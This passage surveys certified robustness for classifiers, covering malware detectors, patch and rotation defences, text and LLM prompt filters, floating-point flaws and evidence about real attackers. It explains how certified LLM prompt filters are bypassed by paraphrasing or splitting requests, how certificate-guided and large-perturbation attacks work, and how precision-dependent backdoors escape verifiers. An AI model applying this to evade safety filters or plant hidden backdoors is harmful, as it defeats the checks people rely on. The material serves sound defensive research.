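These impossibility theorems don't establish how often a filter makes mistakes in practice. Amer and colleagues show that a filter can have an arbitrarily low average error even when the policy is undecidable. For any pattern of use, some finite list of outputs covers more than 99.9% of what the model produces. A filter that passes the permitted outputs on this list and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden output through, and it wrongly blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. The theorem gives no practical way to build the list, so developers have to measure the error rates of real filters.

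A low average error rate may not help against an attacker who looks for the inputs that a guard gets wrong. If one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and half of those attempts get a forbidden output past the guard, one use in 2,000 causes harm, however well the guard handles ordinary requests. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that policies specify a tolerated error rate, along with the pattern of use and the adversary it applies to.

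## How far do certificates reach for malware, patches and text?

Certificates cover the most when they are defined by what an attacker can do rather than by the size of the change. A malware detector can be provably immune to any amount of added code, and a masking defence certifies 62% of ImageNet photographs against a small patch with any content. Certificates based on the number of edits cover much less. They allow for changes to only one or two characters of a news text, or to a few hundred bytes of a program, where effective attacks change thousands or millions.

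### Only one class needs protection

A malware author wants a malicious file to pass as harmless and has no reason to make a harmless file look malicious. The same is true of people trying to get past spam and fraud filters. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) therefore certifies only the class that attackers want to escape.

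Malware authors can also make changes of any size as long as the program still works, because nobody looks at a program's bytes the way a person looks at a photograph, as Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) point out in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*. The true perturbation set is every file with the same behaviour. Nobody can list that set, so a certificate has to use a simpler one, such as all files within a certain number of edits of the original.

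### The tangent-plane bound

Pfrommer and colleagues use a convex score that is positive for malware. The graph of a convex function never dips below any of its tangent planes, so the tangent at a given file is a lower bound on the score everywhere. The score cannot reach zero before the tangent does, which proves that the answer is constant within

radius = score / (dual norm of the score's slope).

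This is the formula for a linear classifier, with the slope at the input in place of the weights.

Suppose the score is x² − 1. At x = 3, the score is 8 and the slope is 6, so the certified radius is 8/6 ≈ 1.33. The nearest boundary is at x = 1, a distance of 2, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The method cannot certify the harmless class, where the score is negative, because the tangent can overestimate the distance to the boundary. At x = 0.5, the score is −0.75 and the slope is 1, so the tangent reaches zero 0.75 away, but the boundary is 0.5 away.

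A ReLU network is convex if the weights between its hidden layers and those leading to the output are never negative. The inputs it classifies as harmless then form a convex region, which is a strong restriction. To relax it, Pfrommer and colleagues can give the network both the centred input and its absolute value, and divide the certified radius by the Lipschitz constant of this transformation. Without the absolute value, their network reached only 73.4% accuracy on its training images of cats and dogs, although they prove that some convex network fits those images perfectly.

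Pfrommer and colleagues also tested the method on recognising one malware family, with files represented as 512 by 512 images and one byte per pixel. Pixels range from 0 to 1, so an l1 radius of r covers any replacement of up to r bytes. The radii were about 100 times larger than those from randomized smoothing, and each took 3 milliseconds to compute instead of nearly two minutes. They call the example mainly illustrative, because reordering unrelated instructions barely changes a program but can produce a huge l1 distance. Inserting one byte near the start has the same effect because it shifts every later byte by one place.

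### Deleting bytes at random

Edit distance avoids this problem by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one file into another. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) certifies robustness to these edits with a form of randomized smoothing. It makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte from each copy with probability p, and takes a vote among the classifier's answers.

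Suppose the attacker replaces r bytes. With probability pʳ, the random deletions remove all of them, and the copy then looks just as it would have without the attack. The share of "malicious" votes can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ, and the answer is safe as long as

share − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ½.

For p = 0.995, a unanimous vote certifies robustness to 138 byte edits, and a 90% vote share certifies 101. The edits can be any mix of replacements, insertions and deletions. Certifying against an attacker who can only append bytes is hardly easier, and the limit for a unanimous vote is still 138.

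On one collection of Windows programs, the median certified radius was 137 bytes, or about 0.06% of the file, and certified accuracy was 91% at 128 bytes. Smoothing reduced accuracy on unaltered files from 98.9% to 96.5%, a surprisingly small loss given that each copy keeps only one byte in 200. Huang and colleagues suggest that some signals survive deletion, such as file size and the frequency of each byte. If so, the classifier may rely on properties that an attacker can easily change by adding content. On a second collection, from the scanning service VirusTotal, smoothing gave a median radius of 68 bytes and reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

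The voting rule can also favour the class that needs protection. If 1% of the votes is enough to flag a file as malicious, the median radius rises to 582 bytes for malware and falls to 1 byte for harmless files. Huang and colleagues retuned the underlying classifier to keep false alarms at 0.5%.

### What attackers add to a working file

Huang and colleagues also ran published attacks that keep the program working. The table gives each attack's median edit distance and its success rate on the first collection. The last column gives the better of two results, from attacking the smoothed classifier directly and from reusing files made to fool the undefended one.

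| Attack | Edit distance | Success, undefended | Success, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter header fields | 17 bytes | 0.6% | 0% |
| Alter unused header bytes | 58 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| Move code to a new section | 17,200 bytes | 73.8% | 56.7% |
| Fill unused space | 34,700 bytes | 57.9% | 85.3% |
| Append sections of harmless files | 2.1 million bytes | 99.2% | 99.6% |

The certificates are large enough to cover the two header attacks, but those almost never fooled the undefended classifier. The attacks that work change at least 17,200 bytes, about 30 times the 582-byte radius. The smoothed classifier in this test used a deletion rate of 97%, which limits its certificates to 22 bytes, so it might have resisted some attacks better with a higher rate.

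However, raising the deletion rate cannot close the gap. Certifying 2.1 million edits by majority vote would require keeping only about one byte in 3 million. A typical file in this collection has about 250,000 bytes, so more than 90% of its copies would be empty.

A radius of 128 bytes has some value. In a sample of files, Huang and colleagues found that 83% of the matches with a widely used set of hand-written detection rules were each triggered by fewer than 128 bytes. An attacker could probably evade most of those rules with edits that the certificate covers. Huang and colleagues also applied random deletion to whole machine instructions and got a median radius of 137 instructions, which covers larger changes because an instruction may take several bytes.

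In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) apply smoothing to 2,381 features extracted from a program, rather than to its bytes, to resist engines that rewrite a program's code without changing its behaviour. They make 50 copies of the features, remove a fifth of the feature groups from each copy, and add noise to a tenth of the remaining features. They derive a certified radius from the vote across copies, but the deletion argument doesn't support one at these settings. A changed group remains in 80% of the copies, which could overturn even a unanimous vote, so a valid certificate would need more information about the classifier.

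### Detectors that added content cannot fool

As with the PDF files, adding content to a program is usually safer for the attacker than removing it. A detector is immune to additions if they can never lower its score. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) build such a detector for Android apps in *More Is Never Less*.

In a linear detector, enough harmless features can cancel the evidence that an app is malicious. Herzog and colleagues' detector instead turns each feature of an app, such as a requested permission, into a list of numbers and keeps the largest value in each position across all the features. Suppose an app's combined list is (0.9, 0.2) and the attacker adds a feature with the list (0.1, 0.6). The combined list becomes (0.9, 0.6). Since adding features never lowers a value and the final weights are never negative, the score cannot fall. Every malicious app that the detector flags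 is therefore certified against any number of added features.

The detectors were trained on apps from 2021, updated monthly, and tested on apps from mid-2022 through 2024. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Detector | F1 without attack | Detected malware that then evaded a white-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| Same design without the restriction on the final weights | 48.1% | 96.5% |
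| Herzog and colleagues' monotone detector | 38.4% | 0% |
| Best earlier monotone detector | 23.9% | 0% |

The attacker could graft up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. The monotone detector loses accuracy because it cannot count any feature as evidence that an app is harmless. When the attacked apps also entered the monthly training data, the unrestricted design adapted, but its F1 was only 30% to 37%. The restriction therefore helps under constant attack, but only slightly against the weaker of the two attackers tested.

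A monotone score doesn't guarantee robustness to additions if they can lower the features. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of features that record each byte's share of a file's text. Adding text lowers some of these shares, and monotone decision trees that used such features detected only 73.5% of the malware under attack. With 40 hand-picked features that are hard to reduce, no attack succeeded. But these trees ranked a malicious file above a harmless one 76.2% of the time, compared with 92.3% for unrestricted trees on the same features.

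A monotone score is sufficient for robustness to additions but not necessary, although Herzog and colleagues cite Gimenez and colleagues as having shown that monotonicity is both. If the alarm threshold is 0.5 and additions can lower a score from 0.9 to 0.8 but no further, the detector is robust although its score is not monotone. Only the yes-or-no decision has to be monotone, which restates the definition of robustness. Gimenez and colleagues prove that any robust detector can take a monotone form after a suitable change of features, but their proof builds the new features from the detector's own scores, so it does not help find a robust detector.

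A proof that assumes attackers only add content can be valid even if real attackers do more than that. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can feasibly remove and disguise features, but leave both out of their threat model. Gimenez and colleagues note that off-the-shelf tools can add sections to a program, but removing certain imported functions requires the source code. The malware's author has the source code, but someone who rents the malware may not. An attacker may also swap one system function for an equivalent one, which lowers the count of the first. The swap would not change the count in a detector that counts both functions together, but the detector's designer has to know that the two are equivalent.

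### Patches that a mask can cover

In a patch attack, the attacker controls every pixel in a small region of an image and nothing outside it. This models a printed sticker quite well. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) defends any image classifier by covering parts of the image with blank masks and comparing the classifier's predictions. Its main threat model is one square patch of known maximum size, anywhere in the image and with any content.

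Suppose an image is a strip of six pixels and the patch covers up to two neighbouring ones. Three masks, covering pixels 1–3, 3–5 and 4–6, are enough because at least one of them fully covers any two neighbours. In general, if masks start s pixels apart, each must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide to ensure that one of them fully covers any patch of width p.

To certify an unaltered image, the program checks that the classifier is right under every mask and every pair of masks, which takes six predictions in this example. If an attacker then puts a patch on pixels 1 and 2, the first mask hides it, so the answer under that mask is right and stays right when any second mask is added. Under the third mask alone, the patch is visible and may cause a wrong answer, but adding the first mask hides the patch and restores the right answer. A wrong answer under one mask therefore always changes when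 some second mask is added.

If all the single-mask answers agree, the deployed defence returns that answer. Otherwise it rechecks each minority answer by adding every second mask in turn, and returns the first answer that never changes. If every minority answer changes, it returns the majority answer, which must then be right. Correctness under all pairs of masks is sufficient for robustness but not necessary, since an attacker may be unable to exploit a pair that gives a wrong answer.

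On ImageNet, the defence had 83.9% accuracy on unaltered images and 62.1% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the pixels, which is a square of about 32 by 32 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. Earlier certified defences relied on networks in which each feature depends on only a small region of the image, and the best of them had about 55% accuracy on unaltered images.

Later work extends the method. *PatchCURE* (2023) can apply the masks to a network's internal features, and *PatchDEMUX* (2025) handles images with several labels at once. PatchCleanser certifies labelled, unaltered images, whereas *MRCert* (2026) certifies images that already contain a patch when the system receives them. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) still assumes a single square patch in its main experiments and notes that most certified detectors do the same.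 Xiang and colleagues also analysed rectangular patches and pairs of patches, which require more or larger masks.

### Traffic signs

Masking works less well when a small part of the image determines the class. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 images of German road signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the pixels. Each mask covers about 9% of the image and can hide the symbol in the middle, such as the digits that are the only difference between a 30 sign and an 80 sign.

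With ordinary training, the defence certified only 1.7% of the images for a small network and 4.8% for a larger one. It certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs for the small network. Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on images covered by pairs of the defence's masks, with extra masks near the centre. This raised certified accuracy to 53.5% and 60.0%, but lowered the larger network's accuracy on unaltered images by 2.4 percentage points.

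They also attacked the larger network with patches optimised against the undefended version. The defended network's accuracy under this attack was 85.7%, so its robust accuracy on these images is between 60.0% and 85.7%. With ordinary training, the defence slightly reduced accuracy under attack, from 76.6% to 74.6%.

All these patches were digital, and Saxena and colleagues leave physical stickers to future work. The certificate would cover a physical sticker if the sticker fit under one mask in the camera's image and left every other pixel unchanged. A shadow, a reflection or a change in the camera's exposure would violate the second condition.

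### Rotation, scaling and brightness

Tilting a photograph by a few degrees changes most of its pixels, so a certificate for small pixel changes does not cover the tilt. Huang and colleagues mention the usual solution, which is to measure the size of the transformation, such as the angle of a rotation, instead of the pixel changes.

TSS, a smoothing method by Li, Weber and colleagues (2021), does this by adding noise to the transformation's parameter. For brightness, the usual smoothing proof applies almost unchanged, because brightening an image by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as brightening it by 0.3, as long as no pixel reaches its limit. Rotation is harder because a rotated image has to be fitted back onto the pixel grid, so turning it by 10 degrees and then by 20 gives a slightly different result from turning it by 30.

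TSS therefore rotates the image to many closely spaced angles and certifies each rotated image against small l2 changes. For example, if every angle in the range gives an image within an l2 distance of 0.05 of one of these samples, and every sample has a certified radius above 0.05 for the same class, the whole range is covered. On ImageNet, TSS certified 30.4% of images against rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction. This guarantee covers rotations of the digital image, but not photographs of a sign taken from a different angle, which also changes the perspective and lighting.

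### One or two edits to a text

Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Huang and colleagues give the example of replacing "likes" with "hates". A classifier certified against every one-word change would therefore have to give some wrong answers, so researchers often allow only substitutions from a list of synonyms. A 20-word text with five choices for each word has about 95 trillion versions. A verifier can avoid checking each one by bounding the effect of each word's alternatives, much as it bounds a range of pixel values. The proof then covers every combination of the listed synonyms, but it doesn't cover misspellings or rewritten sentences, which an attacker may use instead.

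*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) certifies classifiers against character edits. The method bounds how much a convolutional network's scores can change per edit and trains the network to keep this bound at 1, so the margin from a single run gives a certificate. On AG-News, a set of news texts on four topics, certified accuracy was 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two. The topics are equally common, so a classifier that always gives the same answer would have about 25% certified accuracy for any number of edits, which is higher than the method's result for two. The method's main advantage is that it is about 10,000 times faster than earlier ones.

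*CERT-ED* (2024) applies random deletion to text, which is difficult when the text is short. By the formula for bytes, certifying 6 edited words by majority vote requires deleting about 89% of the words, which leaves 4 or 5 words of a 40-word text. Certifying 20 edited words would leave 1 or 2.

### Filters for language models

A filter that screens prompts for a language model also has only one class to protect. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a certified method called erase-and-check, which assumes that the attacker appends a string of limited length to a harmful request. To guard against strings of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), the filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, and so on until it has removed 20. It blocks the prompt if it classifies any of these 21 versions as harmful.

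One of the versions is always the original request, so appending up to 20 tokens cannot get a harmful request past the filter if the filter recognises the original as harmful. The certified share of harmful prompts therefore equals the filter's ordinary detection rate. The 20-token limit covers at least one realistic attack, a well-known automated method from 2023 that appends about 20 tokens.

The extra checks also give the filter more chances to block a harmless prompt. If the attacker can insert the 20 tokens anywhere in a 100-token request, there are more than 10²² ways to choose which tokens to remove, far too many to check. The certificate does not apply if the attacker paraphrases the request or spreads it over several messages, because the original request then no longer appears in the prompt.

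## What can a certificate miss once a classifier is deployed?

A certificate can be mathematically valid and still give a deployed system little protection. The certified answer may be wrong, the attacker may make a change outside the certified ball, or the classifier may be only one part of the system. A certificate can also be false if the computer rounds numbers that the proof treats as exact. So far, rounding has caused false certificates only in contrived cases or when someone tampered with the weights. Wrong answers and larger changes are more serious because better arithmetic can't fix them.

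### Certified wrong answers

Certifying that an answer is correct, and not just constant, would require the true label, as Brau and colleagues note, and a classifier is needed only when that label is unknown.

Certified wrong answers are common when the classifier is weak. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, certified 46.1% of unattacked CIFAR-10 test images for one network at an l2 radius of 0.141. Only 36.0% of the test images were both certified and correctly classified, so 22% of the certificates were for wrong answers. Certified accuracy excludes these cases, but computing it requires labels, which a deployed system doesn't have.

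Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, state as a theorem that a certificate's existence does not show whether anyone has attacked the input, because both correct and incorrect answers can be certified. Their example is a classifier that ignores its input and names the same class 75% of the time. Randomized smoothing certifies every input to this classifier, but with ten equally common classes, only a tenth of the answers are correct.

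An attacked input can have a larger certificate than the original. If an image is 0.5 from a flat decision boundary and an attacker moves it 1.2 straight across, it ends up 0.7 from the boundary on the wrong side.

A certificate can still help someone who receives an image of unknown origin. Suppose the image has a certified radius of 0.5 and an attacker can make changes of length at most 0.3. The original image then lies inside the certified ball, so the classifier gives it the same answer. The recipient can't tell from the certificate whether anyone altered the image, but knows that any such alteration did not change the answer.

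On ordinary data, a certified prediction is also more likely to be correct than an uncertified one. In Tobler and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the network was right on 78% of the images it could certify and about 40% of the others. This pattern need not hold for images an attacker has chosen.

### Do published certificates help attackers?

*Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that uses certificates to guide its search. While an image still gets the original answer, the attack can skip the region within the image's certified radius. Once it finds a wrong answer, it uses the certificate for that answer to move the image back towards the original without losing the wrong answer. The attack found the smallest adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks, and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%.

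An attacker can use certificates and vote shares to search more efficiently for adversarial examples outside the certified ball, although this doesn't break any certificate. Some researchers conclude that certificates and vote shares should be highly confidential. Secrecy has limited value, however, because an attacker who has the model can compute the certificates. It would mainly hinder attackers who see only the system's outputs, and it would also prevent legitimate users from learning how stable an answer is.

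### The charge of "security theater"

In *Position*, Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. They worry that users who hear "guarantee" will neglect other protections. An obvious defence is that a certificate was only ever meant to cover the ball around an input.

The defence succeeds mathematically, because nothing in the theorem contradicts a certificate and a careful reader of the definition would not expect a certificate to rule out wrong answers. But the charge is about how people describe and use certificates, so it needs evidence about users. Cullen and colleagues offer none, although they call for studies of users and point to similar studies on privacy guarantees. Their warning about wording is reasonable, but they have not shown that certification makes any deployed system less safe.

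Several of their recommendations would help even if the charge is exaggerated. They want researchers to compare methods by computing time, memory use and how easily they run in parallel, as the verifier competition partly does. They also want users to know what a radius means for the data at hand, since a ball of radius 2 might contain every image in one dataset and only one image in another. For software, they suggest following OpenDP, an open-source privacy project that rigorously checks its code and proofs.

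A missing certificate may just mean that the certification method's bounds are loose. This makes it harder to accept their claim that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information such a method currently gives.

### Proofs about numbers that computers round

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 because 2²⁴ + 1 is rounded to 2²⁴. In double precision, the answer is 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 even in single precision.

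Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that these small errors can invalidate a complete verifier's proofs. They took MNIST and CIFAR-10 images that the verifier had proved robust, dimmed each one until the proof only just succeeded, and searched the ball around it for an image that the real network classified differently. They tested 64 images with five ways of running the network and found such an image in 82 of 320 cases. The search succeeded in half of the cases that used a fast method of computing convolutions, and in an eighth of those that used the most reliable method.

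An incomplete verifier was harder to exploit. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, because its bounds were too loose to certify such borderline cases. Jia and Rinard could still make it issue a false certificate by designing a network for that purpose.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a dishonest supplier could plant a backdoor that responds to the computer's arithmetic instead of to the input. One of the paper's backdoored networks had 98.11% accuracy on MNIST in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another, on one type of GPU software, had 0.11% accuracy when it processed images singly and 98.11% in batches of ten, because the batch size changed the order of the additions.

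None of the eight verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested detected the backdoor that depended on precision, and four missed the one that depended on batch size. All eight missed a harder backdoor based on the order of operations, though it was never triggered in the environments tested. Szász and colleagues offer no general remedy, but they prove that simple interval bounds are sound if the verifier follows exactly the same order, precision and rounding rules as the deployed network. This proof does not cover the many deployments in which those details vary.

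### A certifier with its own proof

The program that issues certificates can also contain mistakes. Tobler and colleagues examined Leino and colleagues' published certifier, which relies on Lipschitz constants, and found three flaws. One was in the code that estimates how far a layer can stretch its input. This code added a tiny number to avoid dividing by zero, which made the estimate far too low for layers with very small weights.

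Tobler and colleagues demonstrated the flaw by training an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halving the weights in one layer and doubling those in the next. These changes cancel out, so the network's outputs stay essentially the same. The certifier counted 98.42% of the test images as correctly classified and robust at an l2 radius of 1.58. But the researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 images, so the true figure was at most about 13%.

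Another flaw caused the program to certify, at every radius, any input whose class scores were all equal, although such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary. The third flaw was a rounding error that could reduce the estimated Lipschitz constant to zero, which made every answer look perfectly robust.

Tobler and colleagues then wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about its programs. The certifier calculates with exact fractions and approaches each layer's maximum stretch from above, whereas the earlier program approached it from below and could stop too soon. Preparing a network took 17 minutes for MNIST and 19 hours for CIFAR-10, after which each answer took about 8 milliseconds to certify. On normally trained networks, the new program certified at most 0.3 percentage points fewer images than the old one, so the flaws seem to have had little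 effect on those results. They would still matter to anyone who downloads a model from an untrusted source.

### What it costs to account for rounding

The verified certifier makes no rounding errors, but its certificates are guaranteed only if the network makes none either. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests whether the slack in Lipschitz certificates is enough to absorb the network's rounding errors. For the three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii, a search around the certified test images found no false certificates.

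Murray tampered with each network's weights by adding a huge constant inside the network and subtracting it again later, which has almost no effect in exact arithmetic but magnifies rounding errors. The altered MNIST network still had 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier certified 9,549 test images as robust at radius 0.3. At least 24 of those certificates were false. On CIFAR-10, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of those issued.

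Murray fixes this by calculating the most that rounding could change the scores anywhere in the ball and requiring a margin large enough to cover it. Measurements from running the network in double precision before deployment tighten this bound. The table shows certified accuracy for networks running in single precision.

| Network | l2 radius | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | Allowing for rounding, with measurements |
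|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

CIFAR-10 loses the most certified images when rounding errors are taken into account, because its images contain so many values relative to the radius being certified. Rounding errors grow with the number of values in the input, but the margin needed for the certificate grows only with the radius. Allowing for rounding doesn't reduce the number of certified images in double precision, but in half precision the method certifies none.

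The new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted. It also replaced most of the exact fractions in the preparatory step with ordinary arithmetic and a running bound on the error, which cut the time for CIFAR-10 from 19 hours to about 20 seconds. But so far it handles only fully connected networks, which excludes the much more accurate Lipschitz networks such as LipNeXt.

Jia and Rinard discuss other remedies. Verifying a slightly larger radius than necessary gives no guarantee, because nobody knows in advance how much larger it must be. Exact solvers would probably be too slow, and their proofs would apply only to networks that also use exact arithmetic. A more promising approach is to restrict weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes, so that the computer can round away any error. This makes the proof match the deployed network, but researchers know less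 about how to train such networks to be robust.

### Large changes that carry large certificates

An attacker who isn't limited to the ball can change an image a lot without making it look suspicious. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, made smooth changes to brightness and colour that are large in l2 norm but hard to notice. They chose the changes so that a smoothed classifier gave the same wrong answer to most noisy copies of the image, and the wrong answer therefore came with a large certified radius.

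On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had larger average certified radii than natural images at all four noise levels tested. At a noise level of 0.5, the average was 0.65 for attacked images and 0.47 for natural ones. A system that used a larger radius as a sign of reliability would therefore rate these attacked images as more reliable than natural ones, and a detector that rejects only uncertified inputs would accept them.

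The ImageNet results were weaker. Attacked images had slightly larger radii than natural ones at a noise level of 0.25, but much smaller radii at 0.5, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.61 for natural images. Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the possible wrong classes for each image, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

The certificates in these experiments are all correct, as Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge, because the original photograph is outside the ball.

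### What real attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for real attacks of the kind that certificates are meant to stop. They found no incident involving adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They also studied a security company's deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022, it gave uncertain results for 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and a small sample of the others used tricks known for decades.

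The company supplied pages that the detector had trouble classifying, so they would not include an attack that made the detector confidently wrong. Public databases include only attacks that someone noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to submit, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on an optimisation method. Time may matter more to a criminal than the number of queries, so the attack a criminal prefers may look quite different from the most efficient one in a research paper.

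Later papers mostly agree but add little new evidence about attackers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks, mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue. Some turned out to be demonstrations by academics with no malicious intent. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on detecting network intrusions, repeats Apruzzese and colleagues' finding and argues that simple changes made without knowledge of the model are more practical. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) notes that real attackers don't need to keep their changes imperceptible.

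Attacks could become cheaper to develop. In 2022, a security executive quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues said that the expensive part of an attack is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks, rather than the optimisation. Murray has since used AI systems to write parts of the search for false certificates, which suggests that this kind of engineering is getting cheaper.

### A classifier inside a larger system

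Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector as a four-layer system that combines machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, such as repeated queries, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. An attack has to get past all four layers to succeed. The system's response is delayed and depends on several layers, so a spammer may not know what triggered it.

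A robust classifier is neither necessary nor sufficient for a secure system. Other layers may stop an attack that would have fooled the classifier. An attacker may also avoid the classifier, or plant a backdoor in it during training, which a certificate against small input changes does not address.

Even simple preprocessing can change which changes to the original image a certificate covers. If a program divides every pixel value by 0.25 before passing the image to the network, a certified l2 radius of 1 at the network's input covers only changes of up to 0.25 in the original image. If the program first finds a face and crops the image around it, a tiny change could move the crop and give the network a very different input, so no radius carries over to the original photograph without a separate proof about the cropping.

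### New data and new versions

Certified accuracy is an average over a test set, so it may not hold for new data, even though each certificate remains valid for its own input. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the phishing detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted. Certified accuracy of 80% on last year's pages does not guarantee a similar figure this year.

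After a classifier is updated, every old certificate refers to weights that are no longer in use, even if the data stay the same. For Murray's CIFAR-10 network, recertification takes about 20 seconds of preparation and then a few milliseconds per image. With randomized smoothing, each image needs thousands of new runs of the classifier. Frequent updates may also make attacks harder. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that attacks are especially impractical against detectors that change over time.

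A small update to a network does not always require certifying it again. Suppose each score of a compressed copy stays within 0.1 of the original's throughout the ball. The margin can then shrink by at most 0.2, so the certificate also holds for the copy if the original margin stays above 0.2 throughout the ball. Murray mentions methods that compute such differences for compressed networks, but they assume exact arithmetic in both versions.

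### Certificates in practice and in standards

In 2025, Cullen and colleagues wrote that research projects on certification had "remained at low levels of technology readiness". They present two risk-management frameworks, the international information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, as general frameworks that call for continuous monitoring, not as rules that require robustness certificates. An organisation would have to decide for itself how to use a certified radius, for example whether an input with a low one should go to a human reviewer.

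They also suggest that a small organisation might satisfy its auditors just by recording its certificates. Such a record could easily mislead, because it would not show how many certified answers were wrong.
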